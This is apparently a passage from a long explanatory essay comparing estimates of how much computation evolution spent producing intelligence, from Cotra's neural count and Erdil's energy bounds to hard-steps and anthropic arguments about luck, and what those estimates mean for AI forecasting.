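The post gives 10^70, but Ahuja and Schmidt point out that this is probably a typo. They also criticise the factor of 10^6 as arbitrary. It yields 10^44 atoms, which is far more than all living things contain but only about a thousandth of the atoms in the ocean. One operation per atom per second is also much too low. Molecular simulations usually advance about a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds) at a time, so even one operation per atom per step would raise the total to 10^75.

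None of this is close to practical. *The race to build a virtual cell* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers aren't close to building a working model of even one cell.

Meandering Moose is right that selection acts on whole organisms, but that doesn't mean every atom belongs in a measure of how hard intelligence was to find. Selection also acted on hearts, guts and shells, and the atoms in them would have moved in much the same way if no animal had ever become clever. Of everything selection acted on, the brain's activity is most directly related to intelligence, which is a good reason to count it separately. A rerun of evolution with real molecular simulation would take more than 10^60, so that figure isn't a ceiling. It isn't a sensible estimate either, because there is no evidence that a rerun would need to simulate molecules.

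### Starting from the Earth's energy

All computation uses energy, so the energy available on Earth limits how much computation life can have done. Ege Erdil's approach uses this limit, so it does not require counting animals or atoms.

The link between the two is Landauer's principle. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy (roughly, the number of ways it could be arranged) has fallen. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much, in the form of heat. The minimum heat for erasing one bit is

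*E* = *k* *T* ln 2,

where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly the temperature of the Earth's surface, this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Computation that never discards information can in principle avoid the cost.

*Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) turns this into a general limit for biological processes:

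operations per second ≤ ε*P* / (α*E*).

Here *P* is the available power, ε is the fraction of it that goes into the process, and α is the number of times by which one operation exceeds the Landauer minimum. Erdil's calculation, as Ahuja and Schmidt set it out, amounts to choosing these values:

1. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 K, close to the temperature of deep space, this allows about 10^47 bit erasures a year.
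2. Each FLOP probably took 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes 2 to 3 orders of magnitude.
3. Real physical systems use much more energy than the Landauer minimum, which removes 4 to 5.
4. Most of the energy did nothing for evolution, which removes 2 to 3.
5. The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K, which removes 2.

The deductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil subtracts 11, leaving 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The full range of deductions would give 10^43 to 10^46 over the same period. In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil describes 10^45 as big enough to be safe, so it is a deliberately high figure rather than a best guess.

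Steps 2 and 3 hold up well. Together they imply that a FLOP takes between 10^6 and 10^8 times the Landauer minimum. A human brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts uses 2 × 10^−14 joules per FLOP, about 7 million times the minimum, which is within that range. The calculation needs only the energy that brains actually use per FLOP. A commenter on Erdil's post objects that brains are not really inefficient, because any computer has to spend most of its energy sending signals along wires. That may be true, but it would not change the amount of energy brains use.

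Step 4 is the weak step. Photosynthesis stores only about a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and animals' nervous systems get a small part of that. Suppose animals eat a tenth of what plants store, and nervous systems use a fiftieth of what animals eat. Then two millionths of the sunlight's energy reaches neurons. Over a billion years, that would support about 4 × 10^41 FLOP at the human brain's efficiency. The two fractions are guesses, but they show that this method could easily give a total near Cotra's.

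Energy also provides a check on the much higher total that comes from counting fish. If the world's fish performed 10^27 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP/s at the human brain's efficiency, their brains would use 20 to 60 trillion watts. Photosynthesis stores only about 130 trillion watts for all life on Earth. Neurons in cold-blooded animals use less energy, but fish brains are still very unlikely to use such a large share of that energy. The figure of 10^43 FLOP therefore probably assumes too many fish neurons, or too much computation in each.

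### Using the efficiency of brains and bodies

The ceilings that Ahuja and Schmidt calculated from the efficiency of human brains and bodies are millions of times lower than the Earth's energy budget implies. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, also has a version based on the Landauer minimum. Its ceiling is 6 × 10^46, whereas dividing a billion years of energy by the minimum at 300 K gives 1.4 × 10^54, about 20 million times more. This version doesn't depend on how fast a brain computes, so they probably counted only a small fraction of the energy. That could be reasonable, since so little of the energy in sunlight reaches neurons. But the results then depend on a guess about that fraction, so they are no longer the firm ceilings that made the method attractive.

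Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself. A splash takes almost no energy, but calculating the path of every drop can take a computer hours. The Earth's energy budget therefore limits how much organisms computed, but not how much computation a rerun of evolution would take.

### What cells do

Most of life has no neurons, but some researchers have counted its activity as computation too. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (2015) estimates that living things contain about 5.3 × 10^37 DNA bases, the letters of the genetic code. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell count one operation each time a cell transcribes a base, or copies it into RNA. If cells transcribed all their DNA at once, at 30 bases a second, they would perform about 10^39 operations per second. Over 10^16 seconds, this would total about 10^55 operations.

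The real number must be much lower. Landenmark and colleagues cite an estimate that even well-fed *E. coli* transcribe only about a quarter of their genes at once, and expect the fraction to be far lower in the wild. The bigger problem is that most of the count has little relevance to the search for intelligence, because animals have less than 1 per cent of the DNA and nearly all the rest belongs to plants and bacteria. Copying a base is also not an arithmetic operation, and a leaf cell that copies the same gene a thousand times doesn't test a thousand designs.

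*Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian, 2025) counts a much faster operation. Many cells contain protein fibres in which a network of molecules can share the energy of a single ultraviolet photon. Kurian treats each change in a network's state as a logical operation, with up to 10^13 a second per fibre. Plants, animals and other complex life contain 465 billion tonnes of carbon. If each cell has 1 nanogram of carbon and 100 fibres, these organisms would together perform about 5 × 10^41 operations per second. Multiplying by the age of the Earth gives about 7 × 10^58, which Kurian rounds up to a limit of 10^60.

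Kurian's group measured how efficiently the proteins give off light, and found the effect at room temperature. But this doesn't show that cells use it to process information, let alone that it helped animals become intelligent. The number is what the fibres could do in principle. For ordinary neurons, Kurian estimates about 10^25 operations per second from the total mass of animals, the same rate as Cotra's.

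Such totals can grow so large because cells are efficient. According to *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells* (2017), adding one amino acid to a protein takes only about 26 times the theoretical minimum energy, whereas estimates for synapses range from 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum. The same food therefore supports far more molecular operations than synaptic ones, so the total depends heavily on what counts as an operation.

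### Which total answers which question?

| Total | What it counts | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^41 FLOP (Cotra) | Activity of animals' neurons | How much neural computation evolution used |
| 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP (Ahuja and Schmidt) | Energy converted at the efficiency of human bodies and brains | A ceiling on neural computation, if their reduction in energy is right |
| 10^45 FLOP (Erdil) | Energy converted by Landauer's principle, with deductions | A looser ceiling on neural computation |
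| 1.4 × 10^41 to 10^48 FLOP (reply to Sempere) | Neurons plus a simulated world | What a rerun might take, depending on the detail |
| 10^60 FLOP (Meandering Moose) | Atoms, at one operation per second | Roughly how far out of reach a molecular rerun is |
| 10^55 bases (from Landenmark and colleagues) | DNA copied into RNA | How active genes could be |
| 10^60 operations (Kurian) | Changes of state in protein fibres | What living matter could compute in principle |

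The neural total is the most useful count for judging how hard intelligence was to find. It leaves out a great deal of biology, but most of that would have happened even if intelligence had never evolved.

The same total is less reliable as an upper limit on the computation needed to rerun evolution. Evolution's success shows that a given amount of computation was enough only if that amount includes everything a computer would have to do. Cotra's count leaves out the animals' environment, and nobody has shown how much of it a computer would have to simulate. This omission matters less for her forecast than for a plan to rerun evolution, because she expected that a transformative model could probably learn from text, images and video, which take very little compute to supply. Unlike an animal's environment, however, recordings cannot respond to what a learner does, so a model can learn the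 result of an action from them only if somebody has already tried it.

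## Which part of evolutionary history was the search for intelligence?

Cotra starts counting about 600 million years ago, when the first neurons appeared, but there are good arguments for other dates. If getting from chemistry to cells was part of the search, it began about four billion years ago. If the search was only for whatever separates people from other apes, it began about 6.5 million years ago, when the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split.

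The table lists six possible starting points. Most of the dates and rough neuron counts come from Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. For the ancestor we share with chimpanzees, the table uses the chimpanzee neuron count from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* (2015), because chimpanzee brains are a reasonable guide to that ancestor's. The last column is Cotra's rate for all the world's animals, 10^25 FLOP/s, multiplied by the time since each starting point.

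| Starting point | Years ago | Neurons in one brain | Computation by all animals since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | None | 2 × 10^41 FLOP |
| First neurons | 600 million | A few hundred | 2 × 10^41 FLOP |
| Vertebrates | 470 million | 100,000 | 1.5 × 10^41 FLOP |
| Mammals | 220 million | Up to several hundred million | 7 × 10^40 FLOP |
| Primates | 65 million | Up to several billion | 2 × 10^40 FLOP |
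| Split from chimpanzees | 6.5 million | About 28 billion | 2 × 10^39 FLOP |

Cotra gets 10^41 rather than 2 × 10^41 for the period since the first neurons because she rounds the time to 10^16 seconds. Starting at the origin of life adds 3.4 billion years but no neural computation. Starting at the split from chimpanzees lowers the total by only about two orders of magnitude, because worms do most of the computing in Cotra's sum and were presumably as common in the last six million years as before.

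### Whose brains count?

Leaving out the worms makes a much bigger difference. The following sum counts only the species on the line from the chimpanzee split to modern humans. It is not a published estimate, and all its inputs are round numbers:

1. At 25 years per generation, 6.5 million years is 260,000 generations.
2. If between 10^4 and 10^6 individuals were alive at any time, there were between 2.6 × 10^9 and 2.6 × 10^11 lifetimes.
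3. The period lasted 2 × 10^14 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, Cotra's figure for modern humans, the whole population performed between 2 × 10^33 and 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

The brain speed estimate is somewhat high, since the earliest of these ancestors probably had about a third as many neurons as people do. The population estimate could be too low, because geneticists usually put the breeding population of human ancestors at around 10^4, but the number alive was probably larger. Shulman and Bostrom's limit of 10^7 people before agriculture would raise the top of the range to 2 × 10^36 FLOP.

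| Animals counted | Since the first neurons | Since the split from chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| All animals | 10^41 FLOP (Cotra) | 2 × 10^39 FLOP |
| The human line only | 4 × 10^33 to 2 × 10^37 FLOP | 2 × 10^33 to 2 × 10^35 FLOP |

The range for the human line since the first neurons uses Moravec's neuron counts and 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron. The low end assumes that 10^4 ancestors were alive at every stage. The high end assumes that earlier ancestors, with their smaller brains, were numerous enough that the line always had as many neurons as a million people have. Either way, most of the gap between 10^41 and 10^35 comes from ignoring other species, and much less from starting the count late.

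Ignoring other species is hard to fully justify. If a million people each buy a lottery ticket for a pound, the winner has spent only a pound, but winning usually takes many more tickets than one. Counting only the human line makes the same mistake if other lines also had a chance of evolving intelligence. Octopuses, crows and elephants plausibly did, since each evolved considerable intelligence separately from us. It is much harder to believe that every nematode in the soil had a chance. The compute used by the search therefore probably lies between the figures in the two rows, but nobody has a principled way to decide which animals to count.

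### What evolution had to find before brains

Baum thought some of evolution's most important inventions had little to do with neurons. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes the relevant pages of Baum's *What Is Thought?* (2004), which treats the genome as a program and evolution as a search for short programs that work. Baum estimated that the program in human DNA is about 80 million bits long. A hypothetical method that could find the best program of *n* bits in *n*^4 tries would need about 4 × 10^31 tries to find one that long. Evolution could have made that many tries, given Baum's rough estimate of 10^35 creatures.

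Baum argued that evolution succeeded partly because it got better at searching. His main example is the genes that lay out an animal's body, including the Hox genes. These genes switch whole sets of other genes on or off. One gene, *ey*, can trigger the growth of an eye where it is active. Once such switches existed, a single mutation could move or enlarge a whole organ.

Suppose an animal would run faster on four longer legs, but one long leg would cripple it. If each leg had separate genetic instructions, four mutations would have to happen together. If each mutation occurred in one birth in a million, that would take about 10^24 births. If one gene controlled the length of all four legs, it would take about a million births.

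Baum pointed out that evolution ran for billions of years before it found the Hox genes. He also suggested that sex and the arrangement of genes into pieces made later searching more efficient, though he acknowledged that the argument about gene pieces was controversial. This supports starting the count very early. It also shows a weakness in counting FLOP, because a total based on neural activity leaves out the search behind discoveries made before there were neurons.

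That weakness matters less for someone building AI, because programmers already write software in reusable parts. A search over programs can change a whole part at once without first having to develop that structure. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about energy. Much of evolution's effort may have gone into the molecules that power cells, which AI developers don't need to reinvent because computers run on electricity.

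### Perception first, reasoning last

Moravec had a different reason for starting the search early. In *Robots That Rove* (1984), he estimated that the systems for sensing and moving had been developing for a billion years and common sense for about a million. He called deep thinking "little more than a parlor trick", which people had developed through culture over a few thousand years. By 1991, in *The Universal Robot*, he put the age of rational thought at up to perhaps 100,000 years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew the same lesson around 1990, arguing that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can sense and act in its surroundings, because they came so quickly afterwards.

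Moravec's evidence came from robots as well as fossils. Programs of the time could match people at some narrow kinds of reasoning, but the Stanford Cart, a robot that steered by camera, took five hours to cross a room. He argued that the brain is efficient at vision because its circuits for it are highly refined, while people are slow at arithmetic because they do it with circuits that evolved for something else. He estimated that a hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons, rewired as an adding machine, could add a thousand numbers a second.

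This is a good explanation of why computers could beat people at arithmetic before they could see, but it is weaker evidence that human reasoning was easy to evolve. Arithmetic and the narrow problems those programs solved are a small part of reasoning, and a program that handles both well may have none of the general understanding that people use to decide which problem to work on.

### A scaled-up primate brain

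Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, favoured starting with nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom cite him for the view that people could repeat the relevant part of evolution with much less time and computation than all of evolution took. The anatomy of the human brain offers some support for starting even later.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped invent a method for counting the cells in whole brains, which let researchers compare species. They found that the number of neurons scales with brain size differently in different groups of mammals. Primates pack many neurons into a given volume, and a primate brain with twice as many neurons is only about twice as large. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (2013) describes the human brain as a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". It has about 86 billion neurons, compared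 with 28 billion in a chimpanzee and 33 billion in a gorilla.

*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014), by Herculano-Houzel and co-authors, reports that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons. Its cortex, the folded outer layer, also has the expected volume. The ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons outside the cerebellum and cortex is normal for a primate, and some other primates have a higher one. The paper suggests that human ancestors escaped a limit on the energy available to feed a large brain. If so, the last few million years of evolution may have changed the brain's design less than they increased its energy supply.

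A large total number of neurons cannot be the whole explanation, however. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex has only about 5.6 billion neurons, whereas the human cortex has roughly 18 billion if it holds a fifth of the brain's total.

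Researchers also disagree about the evolution of the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the cortex that people use for planning. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (2014), citing the early twentieth-century anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, reports that it makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. *A Brain for Speech* (2018) calls the question contentious and concludes that the region grew along with other higher areas in primates, rather than on its own. Neither finding rules out important changes in wiring, because a count of neurons does not show how they connect.

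### Genes found only in humans

If most of the change was in size, a few mutations might account for much of it. The human neocortex is three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Cortical neurons come from progenitor cells, which divide before birth. Each extra round in which every progenitor copies itself doubles the number available to make neurons, so fewer than two extra rounds would triple that number.

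Several genes found only in humans affect brain development. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (2026) describes at least five families of recently duplicated genes that researchers have linked to the growth of the human frontal cortex. *NOTCH2NL* helps neural progenitors, the cells that produce neurons, renew themselves, and *ARHGAP11B* increases their number. *SRGAP2C* slows the maturing of synapses and increases their density. Most of these genes began as incomplete copies of older ones. The shortened protein then gained a new function or interfered with the original protein, so a single copying error could have a large effect.

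Marmoset fetuses given the gene *ARHGAP11B* grew a larger, more folded neocortex, but the researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, so they couldn't study behaviour. Adult mice given the gene also had a larger neocortex and showed more flexible memory in some tests. In lab-grown human brain tissue, deleting *NOTCH2NL* made progenitors turn into neurons too early. These experiments show that the genes can change how a brain grows, but not that any one of them made human ancestors more intelligent.

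The dates make it less likely that a single mutation was decisive. *Origin and Evolution of Genes in Eukaryotes* (2025) dates the gene *ARHGAP11B* to about 5 million years ago, but *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* (2025) places the main expansion of the cortex in roughly the last 2 million years. Either the gene gained its present function later, or the expansion also needed other changes.

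The 2026 study found that the *NOTCH2NL* gene family most likely expanded separately in humans, chimpanzees and gorillas. Extra copies were therefore not especially hard to evolve, and they were not enough to produce a human-sized brain. The wave of duplications that supplied the raw material occurred in the ancestors of African apes between 8 and 15 million years ago, before the human line existed, so a count that starts 6.5 million years ago leaves it out.

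### Was the last stretch easy?

The time since the human line split from chimpanzees is about 1 per cent of the time since the first neurons, and the human line since then accounts for at most about two millionths of the neural computation in Cotra's total. These small shares make the step from ape to human look easy, as Moravec and Brooks concluded.

But our ancestors 6.5 million years ago had already inherited everything evolution had found by then, including neurons, eyes, hands, memory, social behaviour and the primate way of packing neurons into a brain. The compute evolution has used since then is only the extra amount it took to go from an ape's brain to a human one.

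A search from scratch would have achieved little in the same number of lifetimes. In Baum's hypothetical search, finding the best program of *n* bits takes *n*^4 tries, so 2.6 × 10^11 lifetimes, at one try each, are enough for a program of about 700 bits, which is far shorter than the human genome. The real search succeeded because it only had to modify a program that already worked.

The period since the split from chimpanzees may also account for a larger share of the human line's computation than of its years. If a million ancestors were alive at every stage, Moravec's neuron numbers imply that the line performed about 4 × 10^35 FLOP in 600 million years. About half of that came after the split, because brains were so much larger. If smaller ancestors were much more numerous, the share falls towards 1 per cent. Whatever its share of the computation, the period contained very few lifetimes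 for selection to work with.

If the last step was easy, that may also be because it had an unusually good starting point. In slides on observation selection effects, Shulman raises the possibility that the common ancestor of intelligent animals had a brain that was exceptionally easy to extend. Much of the difficulty would then lie in finding that ancestor's design. The evidence on scaling fits this idea, since a design that still works at three times the size is valuable to inherit. Some of the difference between people and chimpanzees is also cultural, and culture has grown enormously without further brain growth.

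### Which cost would an AI developer face?

The marginal compute is the right guide for a developer who already has the equivalent of an ape's brain and wants to improve it. On the figures above, evolution used at most about 2 × 10^35 FLOP to make that improvement. A developer who plans to evolve a mind from random networks should also count the compute needed to produce something like an ape. Cotra's estimate for the whole search is 10^41 FLOP, so the last step adds almost nothing to the total.

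If evolution needed little additional compute to get from apes to humans, that suggests human-level AI could follow soon after ape-level AI, but it isn't a reason to expect ape-level AI soon. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the rapid growth of hominid brains in arguments about how fast AI could improve itself, and those arguments also concern what happens after a capable system exists.

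It is hard to tell whether a developer has the equivalent of an ape's brain, because two systems can perform equally well while only one is easy to extend. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of chess programs, which beat people at chess with methods that do not carry over easily to other tasks. A program could likewise match a chimpanzee on every available test and still lack whatever allowed a larger version of the ancestral brain to become human. For that program's developer, 2 × 10^35 FLOP would be too low an estimate, by an amount that depends on how much of the design is missing.

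## Could luck hide the true cost?

The figure of 10^41 FLOP for Earth excludes computation on any planets where evolution failed to produce minds like ours. If each planet's animals compute about as much as Earth's did, and a planet's chance of success is *p*, the average computation per success is 10^41/*p* FLOP. If *p* is one in a million, that is 10^47 FLOP.

We cannot infer *p* from evolution's success on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one where it evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 of them. In both, every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

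The bias does not affect every trait that evolved. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it, so finding it on Earth suggests that it is fairly easy to evolve. Finding intelligence on Earth doesn't support the same conclusion, because however hard intelligence is to evolve, any observers would find it on their own planet.

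### What can people infer from existing?

Philosophers disagree about this, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading views with an example. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. One of these people knows all this and learns that her room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

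Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random sample from all the observers in her reference class, the group she counts herself as part of. Before she sees her room number, heads and tails are equally likely. A low number was certain if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1 per cent chance if it landed tails. Seeing a low number therefore raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

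Under the Self-Indication Assumption, her existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. Before she sees the number, she should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. The low number then favours heads by a factor of 100. The two factors cancel, leaving her 50 per cent confident in heads.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence is not evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. The Self-Indication Assumption makes easy evolution about 10^1000 times as likely as the hard alternative, because easy evolution produces that many more people like us. Other evidence favouring hard evolution by a factor of a trillion trillion would barely weaken this conclusion. But the assumption does not favour the very easiest evolution, because we live on an old planet and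 see no aliens, and few people would observe this if intelligence always evolved quickly.

Many people reject the Self-Indication Assumption because it gives such confident answers from so little evidence. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) describes a woman who has spent her whole life in a jail cell. A related rule would let her conclude, from her own existence, that life almost certainly starts on more than one suitable planet in a thousand. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) points out that the assumption also supports absurd theories, such as one in which every planet has an unimaginable number of copies on "other planes", and anyone could make such a theory win by adding more copies.

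Brewer and colleagues propose a rule under which existence tells us much less. If there are *N* suitable planets and each has a chance *q* of producing observers, the evidence supports a value of *q* in proportion to

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*,

which is the chance that observers arise anywhere at all. With a million planets, this counts against values of *q* well below one in a million, but hardly distinguishes one in a thousand from near certainty. The universe probably has far more than a million suitable planets, so our existence sets almost no useful limit on the cost of a success. Evidence has to come from the details of Earth's history.

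### Why hard steps look alike

The physicist Brandon Carter found one such detail in 1983. Intelligence took more than four billion years to evolve on Earth, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion. Evolution and the ageing of stars are different processes, so it would be a coincidence if they normally took about the same time. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than stars age, we should have appeared early. If it usually takes much longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late. We appeared late, so Carter concluded that intelligence is rare.

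Brandon Carter suggested that evolution had to get through one or more hard steps, transitions that would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates such steps with a person who has one hour to pick five locks in a row by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about people who succeed. In Hanson's example of a success, the times are about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The first two locks are recognisably easier, but the other three take similar times. In a successful run, even a lock that took a million years on average would usually take about as long as those three.

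This is because a 100-hour lock is almost as likely to open in the first minute of the hour as in the last, and so is a million-year lock. Making a lock like these harder reduces the number of people who succeed, but hardly changes when the successful ones open it.

Hard steps therefore behave like points placed at random along a planet's habitable period. If there are *n* of them, they divide the period into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, the last of which is the time left over. So, on average,

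time used / total time = *n* / (*n* + 1).

Carter first assumed that Earth would be habitable for about 10 billion years. Roughly half of that has passed, which suggests one or two hard steps. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) reduced the total to about six billion years. Five sixths of that has passed, which fits five steps, though Carter allowed four to eight. His preferred list has six: the origin of life (perhaps on Mars), photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sex, large animals and human civilisation.

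The same reasoning limits the number of steps. Among planets that complete *n* hard steps within a total time *T*, the fraction that finish by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)^*n*. Hanson calculated that with seven steps and 1.1 billion years left, only 21 per cent would have finished as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom take this to suggest fewer than eight steps, but an outcome with a 21 per cent chance is not surprising. The same formula gives about 5 per cent for 14 steps and 1 per cent for 20. The timing is good evidence against dozens of hard steps, but not against nine or ten. It also doesn't limit how hard any one step was.

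### How bad could the odds be?

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate the difficulty of up to four steps: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. For each, they began by treating every order of magnitude of average waiting time as equally likely, from a few minutes to 10^19 years. They then updated these estimates using dates from the fossil record, correcting for the fact that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study fossils.

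With two steps, more than 90 per cent of the probability fell on waiting times that gave Earth less than a 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence. With three steps, about 99 per cent did, and roughly 90 per cent fell on waiting times that gave Earth a chance below one in a trillion. At those odds, producing intelligence once would take more than 10^53 FLOP on average.

Much of this result comes from the starting assumptions. Before any dates were included, the three-step model gave a 73 per cent probability that intelligence had less than a 1 per cent chance of evolving on Earth. The dates make very fast steps unlikely, but they can't distinguish slow steps from extremely slow ones, just as Hanson's times can't distinguish the hard locks from one another. The odds therefore depend heavily on the longest average waiting time the model allows. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge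 this. They calculate that this limit would have to be about 40 billion years or less for the three-step model to give at least a 10 per cent probability that intelligence had better than a 10 per cent chance. They consider a limit that low unrealistic.

One argument for very long waits is that a blind search can be enormous. A protein made of 300 units has more than 10^285 possible shapes, far too many to try at random. Proteins in living things nevertheless fold within seconds, because evolution has favoured sequences whose physics guides them to the right shape. Before life began, there was no natural selection to provide such guidance, which is a good reason to take seriously the idea that the origin of life was extremely unlikely. The argument is weaker for brains, which evolved under selection all along.

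### Were there any hard steps?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there may have been no hard steps. People usually identify hard steps by looking for things that evolved only once, but an event can look unique without being improbable.

Other examples may have died out. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic bacteria around 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them. The first success may also prevent later ones. Established photosynthesisers can outcompete newcomers, and by adding oxygen to the air they destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

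Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to the history of the atmosphere. People need at least 53 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably had that much for only about 400 million years. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, we appeared less than a third of the way through the period in which humans could live here, which isn't suspiciously late.

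Carter had also considered oxygen, but he thought its rise was probably a result of evolution, perhaps of one of the hard steps, so he saw no reason to count the time available for evolution from a later date. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a model in which land vertebrates and then intelligence could evolve only after oxygen rose. Fast steps became more likely, but over 60 per cent of the probability was still assigned to odds below one in a trillion.

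Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their alternative also depends on the rise of oxygen itself being likely, and nobody knows whether it was. They weaken Carter's argument considerably, because it assumes there was no good reason for a delay, but this does not show that intelligence is common.

### Intelligence that evolved more than once

The selection effect guarantees only that everything necessary for human intelligence evolved at least once. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability, is therefore better evidence of how easily that ability evolves.

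Shulman and Bostrom's most striking example is the octopus, which uses tools, remembers and communicates visually. Its last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Crows and ravens, whose lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated from us about 100 million years ago and may be comparable to great apes in several abilities.

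These animals make it hard to believe that getting from a worm to a clever animal took astronomical luck. If that transition happened at random, once in a trillion years on average, the chance of a second case within 560 million years would be about 1 in 1,800, and there are several cases.

However, all these animals inherited traits from the same ancestor. Eyes have evolved separately perhaps 40 times, but they all use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. That ancestor's neurons could likewise have had some obscure feature that was very unlikely to evolve and that every later clever animal needed. The animals also evolved on the same planet, whose geology and history may have been lucky.

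A second problem is that the brain design of an octopus or crow might not scale up to human-level intelligence. Birds rely partly on brain regions that mammals lack, so their intelligence is more independent of ours and is better evidence that there are several ways to build a clever animal. But this difference also makes it less certain that their brain design could reach human level.

No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this tells us little about how hard the last stretch was, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions and occupy the niche that another tool-making species would need. Mills and colleagues note that humans may have driven the Neanderthals to extinction, though researchers dispute this.

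### How much should luck add to the estimate?

Dividing 10^41 by *p* gives the compute needed to rerun whole planets from scratch until one succeeds. A commenter on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* pointed out that a single longer run could need much less compute, and Erdil then worked out how much less. With *N* hard steps, the chance of completing them grows as the *N*th power of the time, as long as the chance is small. With ten steps, doubling the time therefore makes success about a thousand times as likely.

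Erdil used Hanson's model of how civilisations spread through space, which implies that a planet has about a 10^−20 chance of producing an expanding civilisation in 10 billion years. To make success reasonably likely, the run would have to be about 10^(20/*N*) times as long. Applied to Cotra's total, this gives:

| Hard steps | Times as long | Adjusted total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
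| 3 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 |

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* puts Erdil's adjustment at zero to six orders of magnitude, for a total of 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. The upper end roughly matches three hard steps, the fewest that Hanson considers plausible. The adjustment is zero if everything relevant to general intelligence evolved in the last 10 million years, because Erdil thinks that is too short for a hard step.

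But the figure could be higher than six orders of magnitude even if Hanson's model is right, because Erdil's formula works only if the steps are about equally hard. Suppose that nine of ten steps each have a one in ten chance of happening in time, and the tenth has a chance of one in 10^11. The combined chance is still 10^−20, but the run would have to be about 10^11 times as long instead of 100 times, because the tenth step needs that long by itself. The fossil dates can't rule this out, since they would look the same however hard each of the hard steps was.

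Engineers running simulated evolution could copy a world that got through a hard step and continue from there in all the others, which can't be done with real planets. They could then work through the hard steps one at a time, much as Moravec's builder does with groups of parts, and could run the worlds side by side. But they would have to recognise each step when it happened, which might be easy for a large brain but very difficult for a subtle improvement in a worm's neurons.

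### Where could great luck still hide?

The origin of life and the first complex cells could both have required extraordinary luck. Such luck would greatly affect the number of civilisations in the universe, but it would matter much less for AI, since developers don't need to evolve cells or bodies.

Luck in the first nervous systems is more worrying, because an AI developer might have to find an equivalent of any unlikely feature that made intelligence possible. Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once, so convergent evolution can't show that they were easy to evolve. There is much less room for luck between the common ancestor of humans and octopuses and the level of intelligence seen in crows, elephants and apes.

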